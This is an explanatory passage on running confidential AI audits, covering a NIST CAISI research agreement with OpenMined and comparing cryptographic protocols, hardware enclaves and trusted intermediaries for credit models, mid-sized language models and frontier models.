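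In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, so the agreement doesn't require anyone to hide test data or adopt a particular technology.

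### Three cases

For a small credit model, two-party cryptography is the best option. At the speed of PrivFair's maliciously secure version, an audit with 7,012 applicants would take about 2.3 hours. An enclave would save about two hours but require both sides to trust the hardware maker. The protocol should release only counts for each group, since a model this small is easy to extract from individual scores.

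For a language model with 7 billion parameters, an enclave in a neutral data centre is a sensible default. It takes minutes and can handle free-text answers. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions, a two-party protocol without a dealer would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is worthwhile if a leak would be dangerous or the questions are irreplaceable. If both sides accept a dealer, a test the size of TRUCE's would take less than a day of computing, but the dealer would have to deliver about 1.3 PB of keys.

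Cryptography isn't yet an option for a frontier model, which leaves an enclave and an intermediary. The two work better together. If an institute that both sides trust runs the enclave in its own guarded building, a thief who breaks into the institute's network doesn't automatically get the weights or the test items, and a hardware attack requires access to the building.

Many owners will refuse to let their most valuable weights leave their own data centres. The auditor then has to accept an enclave on the owner's premises, where inspecting the machine once isn't enough because someone could install an interposer afterwards. In such a test, the auditor should use each test item only once and leave out any that would be dangerous for the owner to have.
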